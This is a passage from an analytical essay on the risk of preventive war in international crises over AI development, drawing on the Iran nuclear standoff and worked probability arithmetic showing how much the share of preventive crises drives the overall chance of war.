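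By then, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had been unable to visit the main bombed sites for more than 16 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the agency does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

Assurances have not helped much either. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said Iran's stated intentions were "not enough" without strong verification (Iran International, *Iran intentions not enough without strong inspections, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens its nuclear sites (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). Each government wants the other to give up its means of protection first.

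The same article quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, praising President Trump for not leaving Iran "for the next person to worry about". Levy expects elected leaders to be tempted to leave such problems to their successors, but the temptation does not always prevent an attack.

The Iran case is good evidence that the United States will use force for preventive reasons, and that such a dispute is hard to settle even after a successful raid. But it is a weak guide to how likely a war between the United States and China would be, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and faced two stronger opponents that did. An American president considering an attack on China would have to expect a far more damaging response.

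### What the classification changes

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the class in which an analyst puts an AI crisis. Suppose war follows 2 per cent of ordinary crises and 15 per cent of preventive ones, and a fifth of AI crises are preventive. The overall chance of war is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.6%

Treating every AI crisis as ordinary would put the risk at 2 per cent, less than half the correct figure, while treating every one as preventive would put it at 15 per cent, more than three times that figure. Preventive crises are a fifth of the total but account for about two-thirds of the risk.

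| Share of AI crises that are preventive | Chance of war in a preventive crisis | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 15% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 8.5% |

None of these figures is an estimate, but past cases give a rough idea of what is plausible. Governments attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. Fuhrmann's chapter names six other occasions, outside a major war, when a government seriously considered attacking the nuclear programme of a state without nuclear weapons but held back. They include India's plans against Pakistan in the 1980s and the American debate about attacking China. Of these nine cases, only the attack on Iran led directly to a war, a rate of about 11 per cent. The true rate may well be lower, because the count omits plans that stayed secret. The rate for nuclear-armed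 rivals is probably lower still, unless the attacker thinks AGI is about to make its own deterrent useless. The 33 per cent in the table is the lower end of Kennedy's reported odds of war over Cuba.

The 2 per cent estimate for ordinary crises is also uncertain. The five US–China crises since 1995 all ended peacefully, which had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the estimate is right, but would still have had a 33 per cent chance if the true figure were 20 per cent. The record since 1995 is therefore fairly weak evidence even about ordinary crises.

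Because fear comes in degrees, two classes may be too few. Suppose 60 per cent of AI crises involve no preventive fear and carry a 2 per cent risk of war, 30 per cent involve mild fear and carry a 5 per cent risk, and 10 per cent involve strong fear and carry a 20 per cent risk. The overall risk is 4.7 per cent, almost the same as before, but the tenth with strong fear now accounts for more than 40 per cent of it. Reassurance would help most in those crises, but it is also hardest to achieve in them.

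Analysts can also revise the figure as a crisis develops. Suppose a government demands a halt to its rival's AI project in 60 per cent of preventive crises but in only 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Before any demand, the chance that an AI crisis is preventive is 20 per cent and the risk of war is 4.6 per cent. If a government demands a halt, the chance that the crisis is preventive rises to 75 per cent and the risk of war to about 12 per cent. If it asks only for an apology and compensation, the risk of war falls to about 3 per cent.
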